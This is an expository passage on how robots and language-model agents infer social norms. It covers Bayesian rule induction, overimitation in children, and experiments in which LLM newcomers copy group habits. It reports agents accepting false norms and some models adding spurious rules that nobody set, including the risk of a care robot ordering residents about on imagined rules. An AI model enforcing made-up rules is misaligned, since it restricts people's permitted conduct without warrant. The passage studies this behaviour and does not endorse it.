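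Each new piece of evidence changes each end of the interval to a weighted average of its old value and the value the new evidence alone would give. Suppose the care robot is learning whether visitors may bring food into the common room, and gives each new answer a weight of 0.1. The interval starts at [0, 1]. A nurse says yes, which raises the lower end to 0.1 and leaves the upper end at 1. A resident then says no, and the interval becomes [0.09, 0.9]. After twenty answers the gap between the ends has shrunk to about 0.12, and the interval's position depends on the answers.

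Sarathy and colleagues tested the method with answers from 360 people, who had judged from pictures of places whether various actions were permitted there. A simulated agent received these answers as it moved from a library into a boardroom. Of the people asked, 42 percent thought talking was permitted in the library, and the agent's interval for it was [0.27, 0.64]. Everyone asked thought talking was permitted in the boardroom, and the agent's interval there was [0.62, 1.0]. Nobody had been asked about using computers in the boardroom, so the interval for that stayed at [0, 1].

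A second agent was unsure which room it was in as it crossed the threshold, so it counted some of the answers about the boardroom toward the library. It ended with an interval of [0.57, 0.78] for talking in the library. This interval is narrower than the first agent's but, unlike that one, doesn't contain 0.42, so the mistake about context made the agent both more certain and wrong.

These agents learned from answers to direct questions, so they did not have to infer from people's conduct what those people thought permissible. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) used belief intervals on Pepper, a humanoid robot. In each new kind of scene, Pepper also learned by asking its human partner which of its actions were obligatory, forbidden or permitted.

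Olson and Forbus's *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2021) extended the approach to ordinary sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom." Their program kept people's judgment of an action separate from how often people do it, since cheating, for example, is common but few would call it permissible. It treated each sentence as evidence with a weight of 0.9 and left the remaining 0.1 uncommitted, because no speaker is completely reliable.

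In one example, the program is given five opinions about eating on the bus. Two speakers forbid it, two say it is optional, and one says you should. The intervals are about [0.47, 0.48] for forbidden, the same for optional, and [0.04, 0.043] for obligatory. They are very narrow even though the speakers contradict each other, because their width reflects the amount of evidence, not how well it agrees. The program accepts a norm only if the middle of its interval is at least 0.9, so it would accept none of the three.

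Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that expressed a norm and 135 that did not. It recognized all 100 norms but wrongly identified a norm in four of the other sentences. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. These questions tested only whether the program had learned what was stated in the sentences, so the results do not show that it could infer an unstated norm.

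Language models have since made hand-written rules for reading such sentences largely unnecessary. The *NormGym* agents that Li and colleagues tested write down a hypothesis about the norm and give it a confidence score, which is a looser version of the same record.

Olson and Forbus liked belief intervals partly because they need no prior, which is a probability assigned before seeing any evidence. They thought it was unclear where a prior for a norm would come from. But their program still depends on an assumption they chose, the weight of 0.9 for each speaker. Bayesian methods require a prior, but this makes it easy to see how much of a conclusion comes from the evidence and how much from the learner's initial assumptions.

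### Counting evidence with Bayes

Suppose the care robot has to work out whether the armchair by the window is off limits. People looking for a seat avoid the chair half the time if there is no norm against sitting in it, and 95 percent of the time if there is one. Each time someone avoids the chair, the robot multiplies the odds of a norm (the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't) by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If someone sits in it, the robot multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5, which divides them by ten.

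The result depends heavily on the prior:

| What the robot has seen | Prior of 0.1 | Prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 person avoids the chair | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 3 people avoid it | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 5 people avoid it | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 5 people avoid it, then 1 sits in it unpunished | 0.22 | 0.71 |

With a prior of 0.5, the robot is about as confident after one observation as it would be after four or five with a prior of 0.1. It takes almost four avoidances to cancel one violation. The factor of ten for a violation accounts only for the act of sitting down. If people normally object to half of all violations, the lack of any objection would also halve the odds that the rule exists.

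The calculation assumes that the observations are independent. Five avoidances by the same resident might only be evidence that she has a bad back.

A three-year-old who sees an adult do something once and then corrects a puppet is behaving like a learner with a high prior. The prior matters even more here than in the armchair example. Suppose there are ten things an adult might do with a new toy, all equally likely if there is no norm. The child thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a norm requires one of them, but has no idea which. The adult then does one of the ten. The probability that there is some norm stays at 0.1, because the child had no reason to expect one action more than another, whether or not there was a norm. But the child has learned which action the norm would require if there is one, so nearly all of the 0.1 now belongs to that one rule.

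So a child who becomes confident of a norm at this point must already have been fairly confident that there would be one. The adult's manner can add some evidence, as it apparently did in the 2011 experiment comparing confident and improvised performances. A second adult who independently did the same thing would add much more, raising the probability of that rule from just under 0.1 to about 0.5.

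A high prior leads the robot to accept false norms. Suppose the care home has 100 chairs, cupboards and corners that a newcomer might think are off limits, and 10 of them are. The robot sees one person use or pass up each of them, with the same probabilities as for the armchair, and accepts a norm once its probability exceeds 0.6. With a prior of 0.5, it accepts 9 or 10 real norms and about 45 false ones. With a prior of 0.1, it accepts none yet. If 50 of the 100 places were off limits, the high prior would do much better, with about 47 real norms and 25 false ones.

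After five observations of each place, both robots accept the same norms, which are the ones nobody has broken. These include about 8 of the 10 real norms and 3 imaginary ones. The extra false norms are therefore mostly a problem in the first few days, and how serious they are depends on what the robot does with them. It hardly matters if the robot keeps off an armchair that anyone may use, but ordering a resident out of it is much worse. An engineer could make the robot as ready as a child to suspect a norm, but require far more certainty before it corrects anybody.

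### Rules in an orchard

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner of this kind and put it into a simulated community. The agents live on a grid with apple orchards and a river, and they earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Parts of the grid belong to particular agents. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply to only one of these roles.

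The central idea is that each agent assumes the others follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests, but doesn't know what those norms are. Because it assumes the norms are shared, it can pool its observations of everyone's behavior instead of inferring each agent's beliefs separately.

#### The candidate rules

The learner chooses from a list of 68 possible rules. A prohibition forbids an action that has a certain result, such as moving onto a square that has an apple and belongs to someone else. An obligation specifies a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30 percent dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated the list by combining things an agent can observe, so it also contains odd rules, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Each rule starts with a 0.05 probability of being in force, so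 the expected number in force is between three and four, close to the five that the experienced agents followed in the main experiment.

#### How likely an act is under a rule

The learner tests a possible rule against another agent's action by working out what it would do itself if the rule were in force. It plans ahead and calculates a value Q for each possible action, counting apples as gains and violations as losses. It then assumes that the other agent picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), so better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. Finally, it compares how likely the observed action is with the rule and without it.

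In a simplified case that ignores everything after the next step, an agent can step onto a square with an apple or walk past it. Taking the apple gains 1 point, and breaking a rule loses 1 point. Without a rule against stepping there, the agent walks past with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or 0.27. With the rule, the gain and loss cancel out, and the probability is 0.5. Seeing the agent walk past therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 1.86. For a rule against stepping onto an empty square, the same observation would multiply the odds by only 1.46, because an agent has less reason to step there anyway. To raise the probability of a rule from 0.05 to 0.95, the learner would need to see an agent walk past about ten apples or sixteen empty squares.

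As in the ice cream stand example, an action is better evidence of a norm when people give something up to do it than when they might have done it anyway. A learner that models what others want can take this into account.

Several rules can be in force at once, and 68 rules form about 3 × 10²⁰ possible combinations. No program could check them all, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program updates the probability of each rule separately, as though it were the only one. This makes the calculation feasible but causes some of the mistakes described below.

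#### Acting on uncertain rules

Usually an agent plans to collect as many apples as it can without violating a prohibition. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to fulfilling it and queues any further obligations.

The agent also has to decide which rules to obey while it is still uncertain about them. Under thresholding, it obeys every rule with a probability of at least 0.95 and ignores the rest. Under sampling, it randomly selects a set of rules according to their probabilities, obeys those for 10 or 15 steps, and then selects again, so it obeys a rule with a probability of 0.3 about 30 percent of the time. Thresholding makes behavior steadier, but sampling lets the agent try out rules it doesn't yet believe in, which matters when nobody knows the norms.

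### What the orchard agents learned

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran every condition 13 times. In the first experiment, a newcomer that used Bayesian learning watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and learned most of the five norms. Earlier programs that used reinforcement learning without a model of their world had needed millions of steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the newcomer started with a list of candidate rules and a reasonably accurate model of its world, and could see everything the others did.

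The learner had trouble inferring the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, and its average confidence in this norm was only 0.4 at the end. A farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the norm did not exist when it was only hard to follow.

Despite a low prior, the learner also accepted many norms that did not exist. By the end it had found 83 percent of the five real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real. That is roughly 13 accepted norms, of which 9 were false. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6 percent of the accepted norms were real, which again means about 9 false ones.

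More observation did not help either. A quarter of the way through the run with five norms, 47 percent of the accepted norms were real, and the proportion fell as the learner saw more. More observation did help with the armchair, because people sooner or later sat in a chair that was not off limits, which exposed the false norm. Some of the false norms in the orchard were never tested in this way. For example, the learner came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty. The river rarely got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it, so the learner had little chance to see anyone move when it was. A care robot could similarly see no residents in the garden after dark, because they are asleep, and conclude that they may not use it then.

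Other false norms overlapped with real ones. If cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30 percent dirty, they will also clean it when it is more than 40 percent dirty, so their behavior also fits a 40 percent rule. A learner that compared whole sets of rules would find that the 30 percent rule already explains the cleaning. This learner evaluates each rule as if it were the only one, so it counts the cleaning as evidence for both. These false norms are fairly harmless, since an agent that obeys the real rule will usually obey the redundant one as well.

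When the experienced agents followed the norms, the group collected more apples and far fewer orchards dried up. The cleaning obligations contributed most. The prohibitions on picking apples in sparse areas did little, perhaps because agents did not eat the apples they left on the trees.

### When members leave and when nobody knows the norms

Communities also have to keep their norms when members leave. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with six agents of staggered ages, two in each role. Only three of them knew the norms at the start. When an agent reached the end of its lifespan, a newcomer with the same role and no knowledge of the norms replaced it.

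The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for just 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, although a single newcomer had learned most of them in 300. One reason is that newcomers could learn the prohibition from everyone, while a new cleaner could learn the cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner. The other likely reason is that agents sampled the rules they followed, so an agent on its way to clean the river could draw a set without that obligation and turn back to pick apples. The others then saw less cleaning, believed less in the duty and cleaned less themselves, until the whole group forgot it.

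In the last experiment, three agents started without any norms or anyone to learn from. Each sampled rules and tried them out, and the others took its behavior as evidence. Within 300 steps, the agents agreed on some norms without any punishment. The geometric mean of their beliefs, which stays low if even one agent disbelieves a rule, rose sharply toward the end.

Many of the norms the agents agreed on were useless. In about 8 of the 13 runs, they came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty, and in about 6, that nobody may move while facing east. In about 8 runs, they also agreed on a useful norm, that egalitarians should clean a dirty river.

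The useless norms arise because each agent assumes that norms are shared and treats the others as if they already knew the rules, when they are guessing too. An agent that stands still because it is trying out a rule looks the same as one that knows the rule, so the others can take its guess as evidence. When a newcomer joins an experienced community, the assumption is roughly true and learning is fast. But if several care robots of the same model in one home learned from each other as well as from the residents, one robot's false norm could give the next robot a reason to believe it, and the robots could end up with a norm that no resident had ever held. It would be safer for them to give other robots' conduct little weight as evidence.

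### Who supplies the rules

A Bayesian learner can only find rules that are on its list. The orchard agents could never learn to line up for apples by watching others, because none of the 68 rules is about lining up. A longer list would help, but lists grow very quickly. Suppose the care robot can check 20 yes-or-no facts about a situation, such as whether the news is on or whether a nurse is present. If a rule can depend on up to three of these facts, there are 9,920 possible conditions. If the robot also distinguishes ten actions, each of which can be required or forbidden, the list contains nearly 200,000 rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method would have to work out what a person who obeyed each rule would do.

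This list would still leave out norms that depend on the order of events. The robot must also learn whom a norm covers, which in the orchard meant a separate version of each obligation for every role. *Rational learners and parochial norms* treats learning whom a norm covers as a statistical inference from the available evidence.

The longer the list of possible rules, the lower the prior probability of the average rule has to be. If 200,000 rules each had a probability of 0.05, the robot would expect 10,000 norms to be in force before it had seen anything. But with a lower prior, it takes more evidence to establish any one rule. A common solution is to favor simple rules. In one of its tasks, on number concepts, *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) makes a rule's prior proportional to *e* raised to minus the number of words. By this measure, "nobody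 may change the channel during the news" starts out about 148 times as likely as the same sentence with "unless a nurse is present" at the end. This is a reasonable way to avoid complicated theories, although the rules of real institutions often have exceptions.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using a language model as the source of the prior. A language model can put almost any rule into words, so nobody has to write the list of possible rules. But so far, language-model agents have not been good at weighing the evidence. The best model Li and colleagues tested completed its errand without violating the hidden norm in 55.3 percent of trials. The agents sometimes changed their behavior after being sanctioned for violations, but learned little from what the other characters did. The Bayesian learner in the orchard learned only from what others did, without any sanctions.

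The design of the test may explain part of this. The agents could look back at every violation they had observed, but only at the last ten steps of everything else. Compliance at any one step is weak evidence, so it has to add up over many steps. An agent could keep a running count in its written notes, but only if it identified ordinary behavior as worth counting.

Wynn and colleagues studied agents that had to learn a group's hidden writing rules. Agents that relied only on a memory of their last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norm. They did considerably better when a separate component tried to work out what the group required and edited their messages to fit. One version of this component first states the rule and then applies it, much as a Bayesian program would. The improvement varied widely with the kind of norm and the language model used.

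These failures do not mean language models are generally bad at inferring rules. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compared several language models with people who had to work out a logical rule from examples. The language models matched human behavior at least as well as the best Bayesian models did, though the two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules people infer. Learners in that experiment knew there was a rule to find, whereas a newcomer in a care home first has to suspect that there is one. A child's high prior that a rule exists helps with that first step.

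Some recent programs use a language model to suggest rules and conventional code to test them. The program in *Induction and Inquiry* uses GPT-4 as its main language model. It scores each suggested rule by its prior probability and by how well it fits the examples, allowing for about one mislabeled example in a hundred. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) describes a program that learns the words of an invented language, starting with a fixed list of possible rules. It shows its records to a language model only when its observations have ruled out every rule on the list for some word. The language model may then suggest up to five new rules. The program discards any that conflict with the records and tests the rest on four new cases before accepting one.

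The same arrangement would suit a norm learner, which wouldn't need a complete list and wouldn't accept a language model's plausible guesses as norms without evidence. Testing would be harder, though. To find out whether anyone minds the channel being changed during the news, the care robot would have to change it, wait for someone else to do so, or ask a resident.

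## Copying unnecessary actions

A newcomer who hasn't worked out a rule can often avoid breaking it by copying everything the others do, including the parts that seem pointless. Children often copy parts of a demonstration that are plainly not needed to reach its goal, which psychologists call overimitation.

Suppose a nurse at the care home taps the lid of the biscuit tin twice before opening it. The lid is loose, and anyone can see the taps do nothing. A four-year-old visitor who watches her may well tap the lid too.

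In the usual experiment, an adult gets a reward out of a puzzle box, performing some useless steps along the way, and then a child has a turn. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) traces the finding that children copy the useless steps to Horner and Whiten, who gave three- and four-year-olds a transparent box so that they could see what each step did. Later experiments found the same behavior in adults. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip any step they can identify as useless.

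### Why children copy useless steps

There are three main explanations. The child may think that tapping helps to open the tin. The child may know that it doesn't, but think that this is how people open the tin here. Or the child may just want to be like the nurse or be liked by her, which psychologists call affiliation.

*Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) describes a strong and a mild version of the causal explanation. In the strong version, children automatically treat everything an adult does on purpose as causally necessary. In the mild version, they copy everything at first and drop the useless parts as they gain experience.

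Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) spell out the norm-based explanation. A child sees action A, then action B, then effect E, and understands that B alone causes E. Under some conditions, the child also sees A and B as parts of one larger conventional activity, and so thinks anyone who leaves out A is doing it wrong. Adults who clink glasses before drinking view clinking similarly.

If children copy a useless step because they are mistaken about causes, they should say that the step is necessary. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) tested this in *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning*. Most of the five-year-olds they questioned did not report the useless step as necessary, though most did report an equivalent step that was. Most could also explain what the necessary step was for, but were unsure about the useless one.

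In the same study, four-year-olds usually left out the useless step if an adult had already performed it, so they weren't mechanically copying what they had seen. This result is consistent with the causal explanation, because a child who believes that tapping loosens a lid has no reason to tap one that somebody has already loosened. The main evidence against that explanation is what the five-year-olds said.

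Even the children's answers don't show that they had a norm in mind. A child who doesn't know what a step is for may copy it because the adult probably had a reason for doing it. Kenward and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation alongside norms. They also limit their conclusion to devices whose workings a child can see. When the mechanism is hidden, assuming that every step matters is ordinary causal learning.

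*Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (Kenward, 2012) then used the protest method. Three- and five-year-olds watched a demonstration alongside a puppet, which left out the useless step on its turn. Most of the 48 children protested, some in normative language, even after the puppet had reached the goal. A child who thought the step only served to open the box would have little reason to protest once the box was open. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also found results that favored norms over both causal confusion and affiliation as explanations. The doubts that Brandl and colleagues and Heyes raised about the protests against Max apply to these protests too, since a child may be offering advice or reacting to something unexpected.

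Affiliation seems to matter less than one might expect. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children in the 2021 experiments copied antisocial and prosocial adults equally, and preferred the prosocial ones only once they knew the task had more than one solution. Liking someone may therefore influence which of several known methods a child chooses more than whether the child copies a useless step.

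Explanations that depend on social contact do not easily fit the 2016 study, in which children and adults did not know they were in an experiment and did not interact with the person they watched. Of the 100 people who saw the demonstration, 84 copied useless steps, while only 18 of the 121 who had not seen it performed them. It is very unlikely that they were trying to please the demonstrator. *Social Learning in the Real-World* therefore reconsiders the causal explanations, but a norm could also explain the result. In Schmidt and colleagues' 2011 study, a stranger ignored the three-year-olds, who still inferred norms from the stranger's actions. People also follow norms when nobody is watching.

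On balance, norms best explain why children copy unnecessary actions when they can see how the device works. Uncertainty about what a step is for probably contributes too, and matters more when the mechanism is hidden.

### When children leave a step out

Children copy unnecessary actions selectively. In *Rational over-imitation*, Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016) found that preschoolers copied useless steps less when doing so had a material cost. Children also adjust their copying to whether they are learning a practical skill or a convention, according to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025).

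Copying a seemingly unnecessary step is sensible for someone who is unsure whether it is required. Let *p* be the probability that a norm requires the step, *S* the harm of being sanctioned for leaving it out, and *c* the burden of performing it. Copying is worthwhile when *pS* is greater than *c*. Suppose the care robot thinks there is a 0.2 probability that it must tap the lid, and that a scolding would be as bad as losing ten minutes. It should then spend up to two minutes on the step, so it should copy the two taps, which take a second. If the nurse sang a five-minute song before opening the tin, the robot should skip the song unless it thought the probability of a norm was above 0.5.

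The same reasoning can explain why children sometimes copy unnecessary actions even when doing so loses them rewards. In one experiment, 93 children aged four to six could earn stickers by putting tokens into a tube. Some watched an adult perform a sequence of actions that looked like a ritual, and they copied it faithfully even though it lost them stickers. Others saw a sequence that would also lose them stickers but did not look like a ritual, and they ignored it and collected as many stickers as they could. Presumably, the ritual manner makes a norm seem more likely (a higher *p*) or breaking it seem more serious (a higher *S*).

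Whether children copy an unnecessary step also depends on whether anyone skips it. Science News' *Kids are selective imitators, not extreme copycats* describes an experiment in which children copied a useless step when every adult performed it, but when one of four adults got the prize without it, they were willing to copy that adult instead. The psychologist Cara Evans, who led the work, suspects that the children took a unanimous demonstration to mean "this is the way it is done". Evans (2018) points out that most experiments on overimitation use unanimous demonstrations in a setting that resembles teaching, which may make participants think the experimenter expects the useless step. If so, those experiments may overstate how much children copy in everyday life.

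#### Children who copy little

Researchers have found overimitation in several cultures. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) reports that boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls across the cultures it compared. Some researchers have treated overimitation as a human universal, but Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu of the Congo Basin*, objected that the non-Western groups in earlier studies had all had long contact with Western cultures. They tested the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, and their farming neighbors, the Ngandu.

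The Aka children had one of the lowest rates of overimitation that anyone had found under similar conditions. Useless steps made up a smaller share of the Aka children's actions than of the Ngandu children's. Aka adults copied more useless steps than the Aka children did, so the low rate was not true of the Aka in general.

This is one study with one reward task, and a strange device may have meant something different to Aka children than to children who grow up with manufactured toys. Still, it is evidence against the idea that all young children overimitate to about the same extent. The adults' results suggest that people can acquire the tendency, or learn when to use it, after early childhood.

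Aka children grow up to be competent members of a society with its own norms, including strong ones about sharing food. If they do so with little overimitation in early childhood, then learning norms does not require a stage of copying many useless actions, and engineers need not assume that a robot must go through one.

### A debate with an entry rule

Wynn and colleagues used their experiment with hidden writing rules to test whether language-model agents are similarly selective. A newcomer joins a group of two members who are discussing difficult multiple-choice questions. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model with four billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), and the members run on GPT-5 nano. If the newcomer's message follows the group's hidden norm, the members share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise, the newcomer receives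 only "No response." The group discusses 50 questions for three rounds each. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more in later questions.

Wynn and colleagues used 48 arbitrary norms. They adapted 38 from the kind of instructions developers use to test whether a model does what it is told, such as including a light-bulb emoji, writing fewer than 50 words or opening with "Great question!" The other ten involved invented words. One required every message to begin with "gramblix", and another required "drendal" in place of "and".

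With only a memory of past debates, the newcomer answered fewer than 30 percent of the questions correctly, and even a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, mostly failed to follow the norm. Wynn and colleagues tried four versions of the component that edits the newcomer's messages:

- Direct Edit makes the draft resemble transcripts of the members' conversations, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it.
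- Contrastive looks for differences between the members' messages and the newcomer's messages that they refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each member seems to believe the norm is, and how strongly that member enforces it.

These components ran on larger models than the newcomer did, up to Gemma 4 31B. Direct Edit had the highest overall compliance with the norm, at about 61 percent. Infer + Edit reached 63 percent with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 percent with Qwen3 8B. Wynn and colleagues also extended Theory of Mind to estimate how each member viewed the newcomer, but this more elaborate social reasoning raised compliance on six norms only from 20.0 to 21.1 percent.

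Some of the successes may have depended little on understanding norms. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began its messages with the required word 62 percent of the time when that word was "gramblix" but less than 2 percent of the time when it was "zorbax", although the two norms were otherwise identical.

#### Habits that nobody enforced

In the next test, individual members also had habits, such as adding a star or using the word "velmish". The members still answered a newcomer who lacked these habits. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied at least one habit.

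Newcomers that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which take sanctions into account, reduced the copying but did not stop it. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. Theory of Mind identified this correctly, but its description of the rule also listed as requirements stars, the word "side" and the word "velmish", which were only habits.

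The comparison between habits and norms is less damaging than it sounds, because a newcomer had several habits to copy but only one norm to follow. Suppose it copies each of three habits and the norm half the time, independently. It will follow the norm in 50 percent of its messages but show at least one habit in 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³). So a higher rate for habits doesn't mean that the newcomer prefers them to the norm, though it may still be failing to tell them apart.

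Direct Edit is also a poor test of judgment, because it was told to make the message consistent with "the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", and copying the habits was a reasonable way to do that. Contrastive's mistakes are more informative, because it was told to find the smallest rule that explained the refusals. In one case, the real norm was to include a star, but Contrastive concluded that every message had to contain "velmish".

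Another reason not to treat all this copying as an error is that adding a star takes almost no effort, while a newcomer who is refused an answer loses the members' help. By the rule that copying is worthwhile when *pS* is greater than *c*, a newcomer should add the star even if it thinks there is only a small chance that the norm requires it. A selective newcomer would therefore behave much like an indiscriminate one here.

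#### When copying was expensive

To separate them, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's responses to 200 words and gave the members habits that took up a lot of space. One member, for example, opened with a Shakespearean sonnet, and another set out at least twelve numbered steps before answering. The instructions for both the newcomer and the component that edited its messages stated the limit. A sonnet takes up more than half the limit, so a selective newcomer should have dropped it and kept the norm.

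Instead, both accuracy and compliance fell steeply with nearly every combination of component and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half. The drop was largest for the combinations that had copied the most habits with little downside, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that the combinations kept copying even when the downside grew. They contrast this with the preschoolers in the 2016 study, who copied less when copying had a greater downside.

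That is the most likely explanation, but it relies on the pattern of losses. The wordy habits also filled the transcripts with verse and long lists, which could have made a short norm harder to find even for a newcomer that copied none of the habits. A version with the same habits and no word limit would show how much of the loss came from each cause.

### The distractor test in NormGym

Li and colleagues found much less confusion between habits and norms in their simulated café. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other characters a habit unrelated to the norm. When the norm concerned how or when to move, everyone also left by the same door. When it concerned access to places or the sharing of seats and doors, everyone also paused after each step. Nobody was sanctioned for not following the habit.

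GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect record on six of the eight norms and never gave the habit itself as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade using a particular door. The habit misled it indirectly on the bottom door, where it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way and missed the rule about the door.

Several differences between the experiments complicate the comparison, but this one seems to have been the harder test. Every member had the same habit, and a child would have good reason to see a norm in something that everyone does. In the debate, the habits belonged to individuals.

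The debate and the café measured different things. In the debate, copying a habit counted as overimitation whether or not it did any harm. In the café, a newcomer succeeded if it finished its errand without breaking the norm, even if it paused after every step like the others. The perfect scores therefore do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol refrained from copying. Its stated rule, which did not name the habit as the norm, is better evidence of that.

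The models also differed, and GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than a model with four billion parameters. But the newcomer's size cannot be the whole explanation, because a separate and often larger model edited its messages in the debate. In that experiment, the combinations of models that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, so greater ability did not bring more selectivity. Wynn and colleagues did not use a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the pattern might change with one.

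Sanctions were also much easier to attribute in the café. A red X appeared beside a character immediately after a forbidden move. In the debate, a refusal applied to a whole message, which might differ from the members' messages in dozens of ways. A newcomer in the café could also discover by accident that a habit was optional. If it took two steps in a row and no X appeared, it had evidence that nobody had to pause. A newcomer in the debate that left out both the star and the lightning bolt couldn't tell from a refusal whether the star was required.

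The choice of norms probably favored GPT-5.6 Sol. It had already solved these eight without the habits, and a habit might do more harm where the model is less confident about the rule. But some of the perfect records may have involved luck, in which case the model would have made mistakes on a few of these norms in a second attempt even without the habits. With only eight norms, it is hard to say how much either effect mattered.

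Strong models add rules of their own even when nobody plants a habit. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify each rule in the models' final beliefs from the ordinary runs. It classified 43 percent of Claude Opus 5's rules as spurious, meaning that the real norm neither stated nor implied them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 correctly described how to queue but added a required route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. It still had the best overall results, so many of these extra rules must have been harmless, like a robot's belief that it should keep off an armchair anyone may use.

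The two experiments are therefore compatible. A strong model can often identify the norm when each sanction refers to a single act, while smaller models copy indiscriminately when a sanction could refer to almost anything. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate and counting the habits it copies would show whether the model or the setting matters more.

### Copying first and dropping later

Children's selectivity is more useful to an engineer than their copying. Language models already copy readily, and the Aka children suggest that a learner can skip much of the copying. The agents in the debate had no way to discover which parts of the members' behavior the members required.

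Copying everything makes it harder to discover which behaviors a group requires. If the newcomer includes the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", and the members reply, the reply is equally likely whichever of the four they require. Repeating the same message a hundred times would teach the newcomer nothing more. Wynn and colleagues propose that future systems ask whether a message would have been sanctioned without a particular behavior, which the newcomer can find out by leaving that behavior out.

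If it knows that the norm requires exactly one of the four features, it can test two at once by sending a message with only the lightning bolt and the star. A reply means that the norm requires one of those two, and a refusal means that it requires "side" or "velmish". A second message with only one of the remaining two features shows which one is required. Eight features would take three messages and sixteen would take four, but unreliable sanctions or norms that combine several features would take more.

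The care robot could do much the same. On its first day, it knows nothing about the home and tapping the lid of the biscuit tin takes only a second, so it could copy the tap. Later it could open the tin without tapping and see whether anybody minds, or notice that another nurse never taps. If the action were a five-minute song instead of a tap, it would be worth questioning from the start.

Some steps are too risky to test by leaving them out. Suppose the nurse reads a resident's wristband before handing over a biscuit. A robot that recognizes every face might classify this step as useless, but the wristband also lists allergies. Like the five-year-olds who could not say what a step was for, the robot would not know why the nurse reads the wristband. It should keep copying her until somebody tells it the reason.

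## Consensus as evidence of a norm

If the robot sees one nurse read wristbands before handing out biscuits, this may be a personal habit. The robot has better reason to think that the home requires it when every nurse does it. But agreement can support several conclusions, and a requirement is the hardest to establish.

Suppose the care robot notices that all the staff come in by the side door. It might conclude that the door is unlocked in the morning and leads where staff need to go. It might conclude that staff usually use that door, and so expect to meet people there at seven o'clock. Or it might conclude that a norm requires staff to use it, so that anyone who came in at the front would be doing something wrong. The first conclusion is enough if the robot only has to get indoors. But before it tells a new cook that she came in the wrong way, it needs to know whether a norm exists.

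### From usual to required

The step from "everyone does this" to "everyone must do this" depends on four premises:

1. The people whom the robot has seen are typical of the group.
2. They had a real alternative.
3. They had no private reason in common that would have led most of them to do the same without a norm.
4. Each of them decided separately, instead of copying someone else.

Suppose the robot has seen eight people arrive, all by the side door. Suppose also that, as in the armchair example, people comply with a norm 95 percent of the time, and without one they would pick this door half the time. Each arrival multiplies the odds of a norm by 1.9, and eight arrivals multiply them by about 170. But if the car park is next to the side door, people might use it 90 percent of the time without any norm. Eight arrivals would then multiply the odds by only 1.5. And if seven of the eight followed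 the head nurse on their first day and never tried another door, the robot has observed only one decision, which multiplies the odds by 1.9.

Copying can also create a norm where there was none. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes an experiment in which people passed a message down a chain of "generations". The original text said that purple berries were unsafe for Hibbles, an invented group. Participants had to summarize it as if they were a Glerk, a member of another invented group, teaching a Glerk child. In the first generation, 9 percent simply told the child not to eat the berries. By the fourth generation, 44 percent did.

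A newcomer who met the fourth generation would hear many parents agree on a prohibition. But the prohibition came from a single text, which never said the berries were bad for Glerks, so the parents' agreement wouldn't be evidence that the berries were dangerous. The newcomer might still be right to infer a norm if the parents had begun to hold one another to the prohibition.

### What children conclude from a regularity

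Children often assume that what a group usually does is what its members should do. The psychologist Steven Roberts and colleagues told children about Hibbles and Glerks, who typically did different things, such as playing with different toys, and then showed them a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that children aged 4 to 13 thought individuals should behave like the rest of their group and that it was bad not to. The tendency weakened with age, and adults did not show it. The behavior alone gave the children little reason to infer a norm, since the Hibbles might just have liked their toys.

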